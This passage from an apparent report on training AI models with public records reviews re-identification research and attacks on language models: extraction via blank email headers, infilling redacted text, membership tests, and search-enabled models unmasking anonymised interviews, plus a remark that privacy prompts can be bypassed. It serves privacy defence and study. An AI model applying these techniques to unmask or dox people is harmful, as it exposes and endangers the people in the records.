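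6,000 × 1/2 × 0.005 × 1/8 = 1.875

That leaves about two candidates, so the risk that a guess is right is about one half.

The traits are probably not independent. The town has 30 lorry drivers, but perhaps only three are women. If one of the three lives in the parish, each of the other two has a one in eight chance of living there. The chance that she is the only match is therefore (7/8)², or about 0.77. The formula can also exaggerate the risk. A dozen male drivers may live in the parish with the lorry depot, so a man there would be much harder to identify.

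Replacing the lorry driver's job with "transport work", which 4% of adults do, would raise the expected number of matches from about two to about 15. A British standard for health data, which *RAT-Bench* cites, sets a threshold of k = 5, meaning that at least five people match each record and the risk of re-identification is no more than one in five.

K-anonymity suits tables, where each column holds one kind of detail and the publisher knows roughly what outsiders could look up. It is much harder to apply to court rulings. Evert (2025) argues in *Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text* that k is impossible to estimate for such text, because identifying details take no fixed form and nobody can measure what readers already know. For example, a builder could count Starrow's ferry pilots but would not think to count the households on a shared path.

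A large k can also fail to protect people. The six tenants of Mill House are 6-anonymous, which meets the British standard, but anyone who reads the sentence learns the same fact about all of them.

### When the original is online

For most private documents, the number of people who fit the description is a reasonable measure of risk because an outsider has only the redacted text and some general knowledge. With a public record, the outsider may also have the original. A web search for "would narrow the shared path" might lead straight from the cleaned version of item 7 to Starrow's website, where the minute names everyone. In that case, the number of people who fit the description no longer affects the risk.

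A few words from a redacted record can be enough to find the original. NAV's *Can text ever be truly anonymized legally?*, a guide from Norway's labour and welfare agency, shows this with 13,759 real cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In one case, a widower had applied for widows' benefits. The guide masks his name and the dates, places and sums of money, and the remaining text would probably not identify him by itself. But the phrase "was advised that an appeal against" occurs in only one of the cases. The phrases "rejected his claim" and "could not be accepted" each occur in several cases, but only one case contains both.

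To prevent this kind of matching, the guide masks every phrase that could identify the source, alone or in combination. Apart from small words, this leaves little more than "applicant", "born", "lives" and "law", so a model could learn nothing useful from the case.

NAV considers these attacks very unlikely in most situations because normally only the data's owner, such as a hospital with its patient records, has the originals. This reasoning doesn't apply to public records, and the EDPB draft assumes that anybody may be able to get hold of public data.

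Replacing names with realistic surrogates does not prevent someone from finding the original record by searching for its exact words, since the rest of the sentence stays the same. Paraphrasing makes that search fail but leaves the facts, which may also appear in a local newspaper's report of the same meeting. Similarly, if a redacted ruling gives the date and price of a house sale and the land register is public, anyone can look for a matching sale and find the names of the buyer and seller.

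#### What redaction still achieves

Removing names from a corpus prevents people from searching it by name, even if the original records are easy to find online. An employer who searches an unredacted corpus for "Haskett" gets the minute, the compensation ruling and the inheritance notice together. In a redacted corpus, the same search finds nothing, so the employer would have to start from an anonymous passage and trace it back to the original, without knowing which of a million passages concerns her. This restores some of the practical obscurity that the US Supreme Court wanted to protect.

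Redaction also keeps names out of the text the model learns from and away from people who were not looking for them, such as engineers checking the data. It becomes more effective if the original disappears. When a Finnish municipality takes down the personal data in its minutes, a redacted copy becomes harder to trace back to the people in it, but they are still named in any copy that was not redacted.

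Someone who has downloaded all of Starrow's minutes could match them automatically against a cleaned corpus, but would learn little, because the minutes already contain everything in the cleaned copies. The danger is greater when the corpus adds information, such as a shared pseudonym that links a minute to a ruling from which the court itself had removed the names.

NAV concludes that de-identification greatly reduces the risk of disclosure and helps a data holder keep only the personal data it needs. It still advises treating de-identified text as personal data unless the holder deletes the original. For public records, everyone else with a copy would have to delete it too.

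### Tests on real court rulings

Many European courts remove names from rulings before publishing them, so readers can't identify the parties by looking up a named version online. These rulings are therefore useful for testing how well redaction protects people.

#### Swiss drug companies

Kerstin Vokinger and Urs Mühlematter published an early study of re-identification in 2019. Their database held all 122,218 decisions of Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court that were online for 2000 to 2018, according to beSpacific's *Study finds Big Data eliminates confidentiality in court judgements*, which reposts a Swiss news report. They attempted re-identification only in cases where drug companies challenged prices set by the Federal Office of Public Health. They linked details still visible in the rulings with the office's own data on medicines, according to Deuber, Keuchen and Christin's *Assessing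 Anonymity Techniques Employed in German Court Decisions* (2023). EDV-Gerichtstag's *Stand der Anonymisierung von Gerichtsurteilen in der Schweiz* (2022) gives their success rate as 84%.

The researchers used real records but identified companies and drugs, not private people. The headline's claim that big data "eliminates confidentiality" therefore goes far beyond the evidence. The linkage worked because an official source listed almost every possible answer. No such list exists for people injured in harbours, though a land register is close to one for homeowners.

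#### Language models and Swiss rulings

In *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) tested whether language models could name the people in Swiss rulings. They worked with the Federal Supreme Court, which alone knew the right answers and agreed to check promising guesses. The models identified one person from 7,673 rulings. Most of their other answers were words copied from the ruling, or not names at all.

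The team also paraphrased 10,000 Wikipedia biographies and masked each person's name. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, scored 0.71 at naming the people. The scoring was lenient, because a model could make five guesses and needed only one to match part of the name. "Max Orwell" would count as a match for George Orwell. GPT-4 still scored 0.65 when the measure gave more weight to surnames.

The two sets of texts differed in several ways that explain the gap:

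- **Fame.** The team chose long Wikipedia pages because long pages usually describe better-known people. A model had probably seen the same facts next to the same name many times in training. It may never have read anything about a typical party to a Swiss lawsuit.
- **Redaction.** The Wikipedia test hid only the person's name, so works, places and dates could stay. The court had prepared its rulings specifically to prevent identification.
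- **Scattered clues.** News reports about a case often mention different facts, and a reader may have to combine several of them to find the name.
- **Refusal.** The team tried GPT-4 on only the 50 rulings where other models had made the most reasonable guesses. It answered that the person was not in the text, which may reflect OpenAI's privacy training more than a lack of ability.

The researchers also did not know whether anyone could identify the people in most of the 7,673 rulings, so they linked seven rulings to news coverage by hand and collected about 100 relevant articles for each. No model could name anyone in these rulings without the articles. GPT-4 identified five of the seven people when a search program supplied it with passages from the articles, though it gave the full name of only one. The collection also contained 1,000 unrelated articles, but people had already done the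 hardest part of finding the relevant ones.

Both Swiss studies are now mainly of historical interest. Nyffenegger and colleagues concluded that the risk of re-identification was minimal in the vast majority of cases "for now", and warned that it would grow as models gained search tools.

#### German rulings

People with a web browser did much better than the models of 2023. Deuber and colleagues asked 54 law students to recover hidden details in 50 German rulings, with at most 35 minutes per attempt. In 231 attempts, the students reported 379 details with some confidence. The researchers could confirm 262 of these, slightly more than one per attempt. An average attempt took 33 minutes and cost about €7 in pay.

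Several students attacked each ruling and often recovered the same detail, so the number includes duplicates. Only about a quarter of the confirmed details were names of people, and these could include lawyers and expert witnesses. The others included companies, towns and web addresses. The team also chose the rulings to cover many ways of hiding information, so the result is not an estimate for German rulings in general.

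The students relied mostly on news reports and on the websites of people and organisations involved in the case. Other rulings also helped, because a lower court sometimes leaves in details that a higher court removes. In some rulings, a name that clerks had hidden everywhere else was still visible in one place. Replacing a name or place with its real initials gave especially weak protection. Such initials made up 23% of the hidden details the students could attack but 45% of those they recovered.

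Evert's project at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg tested more thorough redaction. Six people tried to undo the redactions in ten district court rulings, which the team had picked because they contained many risky details. They identified one insurance company and one city but no private person. They also made many false identifications, such as matching a traffic accident to a press report of a similar one exactly a month apart. Because the test covered only ten rulings, finding no private person is compatible with a success rate of up to about 26%.

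The project then redacted 17 rulings in more prominent cases, all with known weaknesses, and inserted realistic surrogates. Attacks still succeeded on a small number, mostly because the press had covered the case. Redaction can protect the parties to an ordinary rent dispute fairly well, but Evert and Deuber's team agree that it can fail when details of a case are available in the news.

### RAT-Bench and invented people

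Real court rulings make poor benchmarks for redaction tools because researchers seldom know who the redacted people are and may expose someone by finding out. *RAT-Bench* (2026) avoids both problems by using invented people. It scores a redaction tool by how many of them an attacker could still identify, so leaving in a date of birth matters more than leaving in a person's sex.

The test has five steps:

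1. **Create a person.** The researchers draw a profile from US census survey data, with nine indirect identifiers: state, sex, date of birth, race, marital status, education, employment status, occupation and citizenship. They choose five at random and keep only profiles that these five would identify with a probability above 0.9. They then invent direct identifiers, such as a name or phone number, and add one of them.
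2. **Write a text.** GPT-4.1 puts the details into a medical appointment, a chat with an AI or a meeting transcript. In "easy" texts, the details appear in standard form. In "hard" texts, they appear in slang or odd formats. "Implicit" texts contain no direct identifiers and only hint at the rest.
3. **Redact it.** Each of 12 anonymisation tools cleans the text.
4. **Attack it.** GPT-4.1 reads the cleaned text and guesses each detail.
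5. **Calculate the risk.** The researchers keep the correct guesses and work out how closely they identify the person.

The risk R is 1 if the attacker has recovered a direct identifier. Otherwise, R is the estimated probability of picking the right person out of the whole US population using the indirect identifiers the attacker recovered. The benchmark counts a person as re-identified if R is above 0.2, which corresponds to fewer than five candidates. The lorry driver, with about two candidates, would therefore count as re-identified.

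#### Results in the United States

Across all the tools, the attacker re-identified an average of 44% of people from the easy texts and 69% from the hard ones. Microsoft's Azure tool had the lowest re-identification rates, at 22% and 33%, but it also removed a lot of harmless text. GPT-4.1, using a redaction prompt from Anthropic, kept more of the original wording, and the attacker re-identified 26% and 58% of people. Most of the remaining risk in the easy texts came from indirect identifiers, while in the hard texts many tools also missed direct identifiers.

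The hints in the implicit texts were harder to exploit, and the attacker could re-identify only 32% of people before any redaction. But the tools did little about these hints, and the average tool lowered the rate only to 28%.

The risk of re-identification rises quickly as a record gives more details about a person. When the text contained nine indirect identifiers in standard form and no direct ones, the attacker re-identified 60% of people even after Presidio had cleaned it. Few council minutes contain that much detail about anyone, but a court ruling easily could.

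The benchmark also tested a method in which one language model attacks the text and another rewrites it to remove what the first discovered. In the easy texts, this left only 2% of people exposed when the method used an exact list of the kinds of detail to hide, but 44% when it used a random five of the 15 kinds on that list. This is encouraging for builders of a public-record corpus because, unlike builders of a general web crawl, they can read a sample of planning minutes and list the kinds of detail they contain.

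#### The Malaysian extension

In *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*, Chew, Yao and colleagues (2026) repeated the test for Malaysia. They generated 400,000 artificial records that resemble Malaysian census data from 2000, selected 100 high-risk profiles, and added local identifiers, including national identity and pension fund numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the texts in Malaysian English and Bahasa Malaysia, and also attacked the cleaned versions. The threshold remained 0.2.

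The table shows the percentage of people the attacker re-identified in easy and hard texts. The attackers and populations differed, so comparing tools within one column is safer than comparing across columns.

| Redaction | US English: easy / hard | Malaysian English: easy / hard | Bahasa Malaysia: easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 98 | 100 / 91 | 100 / 96 |
| Presidio | 41 / 77 | 40 / 50 | 52 / 28 |
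| Language model with Anthropic's prompt | 26 / 58 (GPT-4.1) | 21 / 24 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 20 / 37 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| OpenAI's Privacy Filter | Not tested | 18 / 59 | 42 / 83 |

Presidio reached 28% in Bahasa Malaysia, but it removed so much ordinary text that little was left to train on. Its BLEU score, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely the cleaned wording follows the original, was 0.17. Privacy Filter scored 0.94 but left many people exposed. The language models kept most of the text and protected people better, which suggests that they handle local names and formats better. Chew and colleagues used every tool with its default settings, so a recogniser trained on Malaysian documents might close much of the gap.

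The attacker at first re-identified only 5% of people from the implicit texts in Malaysian English. To reach 35%, the team had to strengthen the clues by hand in 61 of the 100 texts. It left the Bahasa Malaysia results out of its main comparison because the clues in those texts were too weak. It is evidently difficult to write a text that identifies someone through hints alone, even on purpose.

#### What the scores mean for public records

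None of these texts is a public record, and the percentages do not estimate the share of people at risk in a real corpus. The people in both benchmarks were deliberately chosen because they were easy to single out, which raises the scores. Two other features make the tests understate the risk for council minutes. In the American benchmark, the search for each person covers the whole US population, while a reader of Starrow's minutes already knows which district to search. The attacker also only reads the cleaned text and guesses, without looking for the original.

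### Models that search the web

Several studies from 2026 gave models that missing ability or combined them with search software. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) summarises the earlier ones. Two of these tried to identify professionals from interviews about how they used AI, which Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. Li re-identified six of 24 people whose interviews mentioned specific research projects, by matching the projects to publications. Lermen and colleagues re-identified nine of 33 scientists and also linked accounts on Hacker News and Reddit to people on a large scale. Ko and colleagues found that a model may work out someone's identity during an ordinary analysis without being asked.

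Wen and Li then examined all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that passed several rounds of checking. The interviews are real but not public records, and nobody outside Anthropic can be sure the matches are right.

Wen and Li had a language model write 822 artificial interviews from web pages about real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum, so that the correct identities would be known. They removed names and other direct identifiers, then told models to identify each speaker using up to ten web searches. The five best configurations named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews, with average times of 41 to 258 seconds per interview. In 506 of the 822 interviews, at least one configuration named the right person.

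Even without web access, three of the models identified 15% to 28% of the speakers from what they had learned in training. All three have open weights, so anyone can download and run them, and a company cannot count on a provider's safeguards to prevent misuse.

The six strongest search-enabled configurations were also correct on 89% to 97% of the guesses they rated as high-confidence. An attacker with thousands of redacted texts could therefore discard the less confident guesses and keep a fairly reliable list of names. Wrong guesses can hurt people too. For some interviews, the right name came up in the search results but the model did not choose it. In 82% of those cases, it named a specific wrong person. If the text were a criminal ruling, that mistake would link an innocent person to someone else's offence.

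Standard name removal gave limited protection. Wen and Li ran Presidio, a redaction tool, on 143 interviews in which at least one configuration had already identified the speaker. Average accuracy fell from 75% to 62%, and at least one configuration could still name the speaker in 85% of the interviews. The tool left in ordinary phrases about a job, a project and a period of time, which were enough to identify the speaker. Replacing true details with false ones lowered average accuracy to 34%, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still identified the speaker.

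Telling the models to protect privacy lowered accuracy further, to 22%, but in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it. An attacker could also avoid this instruction by writing a different prompt.

#### How far this applies to council minutes

The speakers in this test had all put information about themselves online. Most people in council minutes have a much smaller presence on the web, which should make them harder to find. But once the right name appeared in the search results, the models identified the speaker 91% of the time. Starrow's own website could put Mrs Haskett's name in those results. Wen and Li hid all results from the Reddit forum where their subjects had introduced themselves, but nobody would hide the original minutes from a real attacker.

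Trying to re-identify people also takes less time than it did. In 2023 a law student needed about half an hour per ruling, while in 2026 the best models needed at most a few minutes per interview, though the tasks differed. The EDPB expects AI agents to further reduce the time needed to gather and combine public information. A corpus that was anonymous in 2023 because tracing people took too much effort may no longer be anonymous, and the draft recommends checking again periodically.

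The attacks can also guide redaction. Wen and Li recorded which details the models searched for and trained a small model to mark similar passages. Removing those passages changed only 2.6% of the characters and lowered the attacks' average accuracy to 35%, compared with 62% for Presidio. A tool trained this way on public records might learn to mark "a retired ferry pilot". Someone could still search for an unusual sentence that the tool left intact, so a builder whose sources are still online would also have to reword the text or accept that readers can find the original.

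## What a trained model can reveal about people in its records

A developer can keep a corpus private and still expose the people named in it, because a model trained on the corpus may repeat parts of it to users. Nobody can search the model for a person's name the way they could search the text, and the model never reproduces most passages word for word. It does reproduce some, however, and researchers have several ways of finding them.

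### How researchers measure memorisation

Under the broad definition in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), a model has memorised a text if someone can work out from the model itself whether the text was in its training data. In the standard test, a tester takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. To look for Mrs Haskett's address, a tester could type the minute as far as "Doreen Haskett, 12 Quarry" and see whether the model continues with "Lane, Low Fenning". In 2021, researchers used openings like this to recover personal details from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In 2023, others extracted training text from ChatGPT with simple, repetitive prompts.

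Exact matching misses near-copies. If the model writes "Quarry Lane 12" instead of the address exactly as recorded, the test doesn't count it as a match, but the output still reveals which house it is. In *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling*, Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal (2025) warn that such measures can give the false impression that nobody can extract anything.

The test can also exaggerate the harm when records are public, because someone who copies the opening of the minute from Starrow's website can read the address there too. Extraction adds the most risk when the record is no longer online, or when someone can extract the information without any knowledge of the record.

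#### Membership tests

A membership test checks only whether a particular text was in the training data. The simplest version uses the model's prediction error, which training tries to reduce. If the model predicts the Starrow minute much better than similar minutes that were not in its training data, it was probably trained on the Starrow minute. Membership alone can be sensitive, since everyone facing compulsory care in a corpus of such rulings has been in court over an addiction.

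Boutet and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-type models, which fill in missing words, on hospital reports. To test whether a patient's reports were in the training data, they counted how many of the patient's rare words a model could predict. On the largest model, the test correctly flagged 31% of the patients in the training data, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of those outside it. Replacing names and other direct identifiers with "X" before training lowered this only to about 27%. This was an audit by testers who had the original reports, and a stranger would find it harder.

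Even that success rate leaves a lot of doubt about whether any one person flagged is in the records. Suppose that 1,000 of a region's 100,000 adults appear in the compulsory-care rulings. A test with the same error rates would flag 310 of them, along with 990 of the other 99,000. Fewer than a quarter of the people flagged would be in the rulings.

A different test works on chatbots that look up documents before answering. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker submits part of a document and compares the chatbot's answer with the rest of it. A close match suggests that the document is in the chatbot's database. This could work on a council's chatbot even if the underlying model had memorised nothing.

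### Why repetition raises the risk

Makhlouf and colleagues also measured how often models reveal contact details, according to how many times the models have seen them. They used emails from the energy company Enron, which a US regulator published after Enron collapsed. The emails are part of the Pile, a large collection of training text, so the researchers could check every address and phone number against the source. They ran seven models with up to six billion parameters, using three kinds of prompt and 5,000 prompts per run. The table shows the share of details that were revealed in at least one of the 63 runs.

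| Times in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 2–3 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 4–5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 6–13 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 14–49 (phones: 14–45) | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| 50 or more (phones: 46 or more) | 26.9% | 26.3% |

The same public notice may appear in a gazette, a council file and a national portal, and van Oort and colleagues did not remove duplicates across such collections for GPT-NL. In the Enron figures, going from one copy to three makes little difference to the recovery rate by itself. But developers also repeat parts of a corpus during training. If they train on three copies five times each, the model processes the notice 15 times, which is about where the recovery rate starts to climb. This comparison is rough because the Enron counts are of copies in the text, not repeated training on the same copy.

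A trained model is probably more likely to reveal details that recur in many different documents. Mrs Haskett applies for one ramp, but K. Maddox's name, phone number and email address may be at the foot of every letter the permits office sends. Junior officials may therefore be more exposed than applicants, whose details seem more private. Removing duplicate documents would not protect K. Maddox much, because the letters are all different.

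Larger models also memorise more. One comparison used four models that differed only in size, all small by current standards. When prompted with a blank email header, the model with 160 million parameters produced an average of six real email addresses per run, while the one with 1.4 billion produced 263.

### Recent extraction experiments

Three other experiments cover different kinds of text and attack. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) gave models the 200 tokens that came before a contact detail on a web page. *Simple Yet Effective* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used published Chinese legal documents to simulate five institutions, such as courts, that fine-tune a shared model without showing each other their files. One institution then used wording from its own files to extract details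 from another's. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tested models that can fill a gap using the words on both sides of it.

| Experiment | Model | Text attacked | Attack | Details recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makhlouf and colleagues | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | Enron emails | 5,000 blank email headers | 374 of 86,689 email addresses (0.4%) |
| Nazare and colleagues | GPT-J, 6 billion | Web pages | One prompt per detail | 15% of 4,695 email addresses, 17% of 3,000 phone numbers |
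| Same | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Same | Same | 7% and 13% |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3, 8 billion | Chinese legal documents | About 1.1 million queries | 31% of 8,870 details |
| Same | Qwen1, 8 billion | Same | About 45 million queries | 56% |
| *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* | LLaDA, 8 billion, fine-tuned | Enron emails | A redacted copy of the emails | 40.5% of email addresses, 28.9% of phone numbers |

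Prompting with blank headers is the most worrying attack, even though its success rate is the lowest. The attacker doesn't need to know any real email, and the prompts yielded about one real address for every 13 tries. Anyone could try the same with the standard heading of a council minute.

The legal documents are the closest to a public-record corpus, but their high extraction rates are hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues counted a detail as extracted if any answer began with it, whether or not the answer connected it to the right person. Names, addresses and birthdays came out most often. A century has only about 36,500 possible birth dates, so a model that makes a million guesses will match many real ones by chance.

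The team's own comparison supports this doubt. The fine-tuned Qwen1 model produced 2,483 of the details, but the original model, which had not been trained on the institutions' files in this experiment, produced 2,319. Hu and colleagues suspect that the original model had already seen the same published documents. Chance could also explain part of the overlap. The count alone doesn't show how much of the overlap each explanation accounts for, and the two have different consequences for people in the records.

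The same problem affects the experiment's most discouraging result. When the team replaced the personal details with asterisks before fine-tuning, the extraction rate fell only from 22.93% to 22.74%. Some of the extracted details no longer appeared anywhere in the cleaned text, so the model could not have learned them from fine-tuning. The result therefore doesn't show that cleaning is useless, but it does suggest that cleaning a small fine-tuning corpus achieves little if the original model learned from uncleaned copies of the same records.

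#### Filling in a redacted corpus

The infilling experiment illustrates a risk of publishing a redacted corpus after training a model on the original. Suppose a company trains a model on Starrow's original minutes, then publishes a redacted version so that others can inspect it. An attacker can give the model each redacted sentence and ask it to fill in the blank. Before fine-tuning on the emails, LLaDA filled in only 1.4% of the missing email addresses correctly, so most of its later success came from that training. A builder can avoid the problem by training the model on the same redacted text it publishes.

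#### Other languages and other words

Translating a prompt does not reliably prevent a model from revealing personal data. Nazare and colleagues translated English prompts into French, German, Italian and Spanish. They searched online for a sample of the translations and found no copies. Even so, one Llama model revealed 91% as many Twitter handles when prompted in Italian as in English. This may be partly because a model can sometimes guess a handle or an email address from a name in the prompt. Phone numbers are much harder to guess, and the translated prompts recovered at most 29% as many of them as the English prompts did.

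Rewording the prompts had a larger effect. English paraphrases recovered only about a quarter to a third as many handles and email addresses as the original wording. An attacker who remembers roughly what a record said is therefore much less dangerous to the people in it than one who has the exact text.

### Repeating, inferring and inventing

If a model gives 12 Quarry Lane as Mrs Haskett's address, it may have repeated a true detail from its training text. A model can also infer a detail it never saw. Given a redacted account of a man who can no longer reach his front door, it may infer that he uses a wheelchair. Makhlouf and colleagues found that newer models trained on more text were generally better at inferring traits such as age, location and occupation, though those models differed in other ways too. Cleaning the training data does little to prevent such inferences, because the clues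 can come from text the user supplies.

Models also invent details. When asked, for example, to send an email to an unnamed address, one model in the Enron experiment wrote an average of 1,632 distinct email-like strings per run, of which only 27 matched real Enron addresses. Most of the others probably belonged to nobody. The harm is greater when a model invents a claim about a real person.

#### The Norwegian complaint

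Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private individual in Norway, asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), it answered that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year sentence. None of this was true, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. Noyb, a campaign group, complained to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025, arguing that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate. Holmen wanted the authority to fine OpenAI, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*.

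The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* notes that it is unclear how ChatGPT produced its answer about Holmen. The true details may have come from training text or been correct by chance. Either way, they made the story more dangerous, because a neighbour who recognised the family might believe the false parts too.

ChatGPT later began searching the web when users asked about people, and it stopped repeating the accusation. According to the complaint, incorrect data may still be inside the model. That is hard to establish for an invented story, because the model may have put together likely-sounding words without ever storing the story as a fact. In that case, OpenAI would have no single entry to delete.

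#### The court reporter

Court reporting played a clearer part in a 2024 German case, in which Martin Bernklau, a journalist in Tübingen, typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) reports that the chatbot described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widowers. He had covered trials for crimes like these for years. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* explains that the system had confused him with the defendants, and warns that the same could happen to lawyers and judges.

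Along with the false crimes, Copilot gave out his real address and phone number and a route to his home, according to Futurism's *This seriously violates my human dignity*. Copilot can search the web, so the confusion may have come from articles it had just retrieved rather than from its training.

Officials named in public records are in a similar position. A case officer, K. Maddox, might be named beside hundreds of fines for dumping rubbish, and a model might wrongly describe Maddox as the offender. Replacing the name with "the case officer" removes the connection between Maddox and the fines from the training text. But it can't protect someone like Holmen if the model invented the accusation with no basis in that text.

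### Remedies during and after training

Cleaning the text before training has an advantage over every later remedy, because a model can't memorise a name that was never in its training text. It also protects people if someone gets hold of the corpus. The remedies below leave personal details in the corpus, but some of them protect details that a recogniser would miss.

#### Removing duplicates

Deleting repeated documents takes little effort and doesn't require deciding which details are personal. It also limits the damage when cleaning misses a name, since a model is less likely to reproduce a name that appears once than one that appears fifty times. But it offers much less certainty than cleaning, because models sometimes reproduced even details that appeared only once in the Enron emails. It also doesn't remove a phone number that appears in many different letters.

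#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result of training. For any two training sets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of models that training might produce:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

M is the training procedure, which includes some randomness. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a very small allowance for cases that break the limit. If ε is 0.1, including Mrs Haskett's minute can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely, apart from that allowance. To do this, the training program caps how far each record can move the model's internal numbers, then adds random noise.

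The noise makes the model less accurate. Boutet and colleagues used ε = 8, which gives only a weak formal guarantee because e^ε is about 2,981. Even then, the largest model predicted missing words with an accuracy of only about 0.50, compared with about 0.83 after ordinary training. In practice the model revealed few identifiers, so the protection was better than the guarantee alone would suggest.

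The limit also applies to one record at a time. If the corpus contains three copies of the Starrow minute, the ε for all three together is three times as high, so builders still need to remove duplicates. Unlike cleaning, differential privacy covers everything in a record, including the harbour accident, without anyone having to mark it.

#### Training that avoids identifiers

Boutet and colleagues propose leaving identifiers in the text but never training the model to predict them. Their method has three steps:

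1. A recogniser marks direct identifiers, such as names.
2. A second program marks every word that appears in only one person's documents.
3. Training hides random words for the model to guess, but never the marked ones. They remain visible as context for the other words.

In the hospital reports, 60% of distinct words appeared in only one patient's documents, but these words made up less than 3% of the running text. Excluding them leaves almost all of the text for the model to learn from. The method can also mark pairs of words, such as "ferry pilot", which might appear only in Mrs Haskett's records even if "pilot" appears in several people's.

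The team scored privacy as the share of identifiers that the model never predicted. The largest model scored about 0.99 with this method, 0.92 after prolonged ordinary training and just over 0.94 when "X" had replaced the direct identifiers. The share of patients flagged by the membership test fell from 31% without protection to 2% with it.

A test on 15,496 sentences from Indian court judgments showed the same pattern, but the researchers treated each sentence as a separate person. If a judgment mentions a ferry pilot in two sentences, the phrase "ferry pilot" no longer looks unique, and the model may learn it. Grouping all the sentences about one person would give better protection, but it requires knowing which person each sentence is about.

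These were small BERT-type models, which fill in missing words. A chatbot developer could try something similar by ignoring the penalty on marked words during training, but these results don't show how well that would work.

How the new method compares with cleaning the text depends on what the model is used for. Replacing direct identifiers with "X" lowered the largest model's accuracy at predicting words from 0.83 to 0.79. But when the team used the models to classify patients by smoking status and obesity-related illnesses, the ordinary model, the model trained on cleaned text and the model trained with the new method all scored the same.

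#### Unlearning and editing

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer produces something it learned. *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) describes a related approach that edits particular memorised details. Both approaches avoid the expense of training a new model and suit a single known problem, such as a victim's name that a court has since removed from a ruling.

Deleting facts from a trained model is a poor substitute for cleaning a million records, because the developer first has to know what the model memorised. The deletion may also be incomplete. Nazare and colleagues cite research in which a fact deleted in English typically survived in Spanish or Chinese. A Welsh council that tests its model only in English could miss facts that survive in Welsh.

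#### Output filters

A filter checks a chatbot's prompts or answers and blocks certain ones. It is quick to add and can stop false statements as well as true ones, which cleaning cannot reliably do. In an earlier complaint about a public figure's wrong date of birth, OpenAI told noyb that it could not correct the data and could only block it on certain prompts. Microsoft's attempts to remove the false claims about Bernklau worked only temporarily, according to the AI Incident Database.

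Filters that look for exact passages are easy to get around because a model can state the same facts in other words. The title of a 2023 paper cited in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes preventing verbatim output as giving "a false sense of privacy". Blocking a name catches more, but a filter for "Paul Wray" would also block text about the footballer with the same name. And if a developer releases the model itself, anyone can run it without the filter.

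### When a model counts as anonymous

A developer might argue that a model contains only numbers and so holds no personal data. EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects this as a general rule, because information can relate to a person even in encoded form. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if both of these are insignificant for every person in the training data:

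- the likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model
- the likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident

Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get personal information from a model. These depend on the training text, the available technology, the time and money an attack would take, and what else the attacker could find out. They also depend on who can access the model, so one on a council's internal network may need less testing than one that anyone can download.

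The opinion gives no number for "insignificant". GPT-J would presumably fail, since blank headers are enough to extract hundreds of real addresses. A model that had seen each address only once would be harder to judge. Because the test protects every person, a low average extraction rate is not enough if K. Maddox's phone number is easy to extract.

A model cannot be anonymous if its purpose is to provide personal data from its training. An example would be a model built to answer questions about Councillor Birtles's votes without looking them up. A developer who wants an anonymous model but also needs answers about councillors could keep the votes in a separate database, though the database would still contain personal data.

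If a model isn't anonymous, the GDPR still applies when someone uses it. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that researchers may then be responsible for the personal data in their models and need a legal basis for processing it. A company that deploys another developer's model should check whether that developer processed the training data unlawfully. If the developer did, but can show that it later made the model anonymous, the EDPB considers that the breach should not affect the model's later use.

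Cleaning the records can support a claim of anonymity, since authorities look at how a developer chose and prepared its data. But most councils would start from a model that someone else trained on the open web. Boutet and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning such a model does not make it anonymous, even if it memorises no one in the process, because the original model may still reveal people from its earlier training. Starrow therefore could not promise that its fine-tuned model was anonymous, even if it had cleaned its minutes perfectly.

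## Testing a corpus and correcting it after release

After a tool has replaced the names in Starrow's minutes, the builder still doesn't know how many real names the tool missed. The tool's published scores come from other texts, so someone has to check a sample of this corpus. Even a careful check will miss something, and councils and courts keep correcting their records, so the builder also needs a way to fix the corpus after release.

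### Sampling for missed identifiers

Checkers should read the original documents, not the cleaned ones, because in text with realistic surrogates nobody can tell whether "Joan Pell" is an invented name or a resident whom the tool missed. The originals should be unmarked, because checkers who can see the tool's choices tend to accept them, which was a risk in AOC's trial. The builder should ask checkers to mark everything that ought to be removed, then compare their marks with the tool's record of what it replaced. The checkers will see unredacted personal data, so they need secure computers and a duty of confidentiality.

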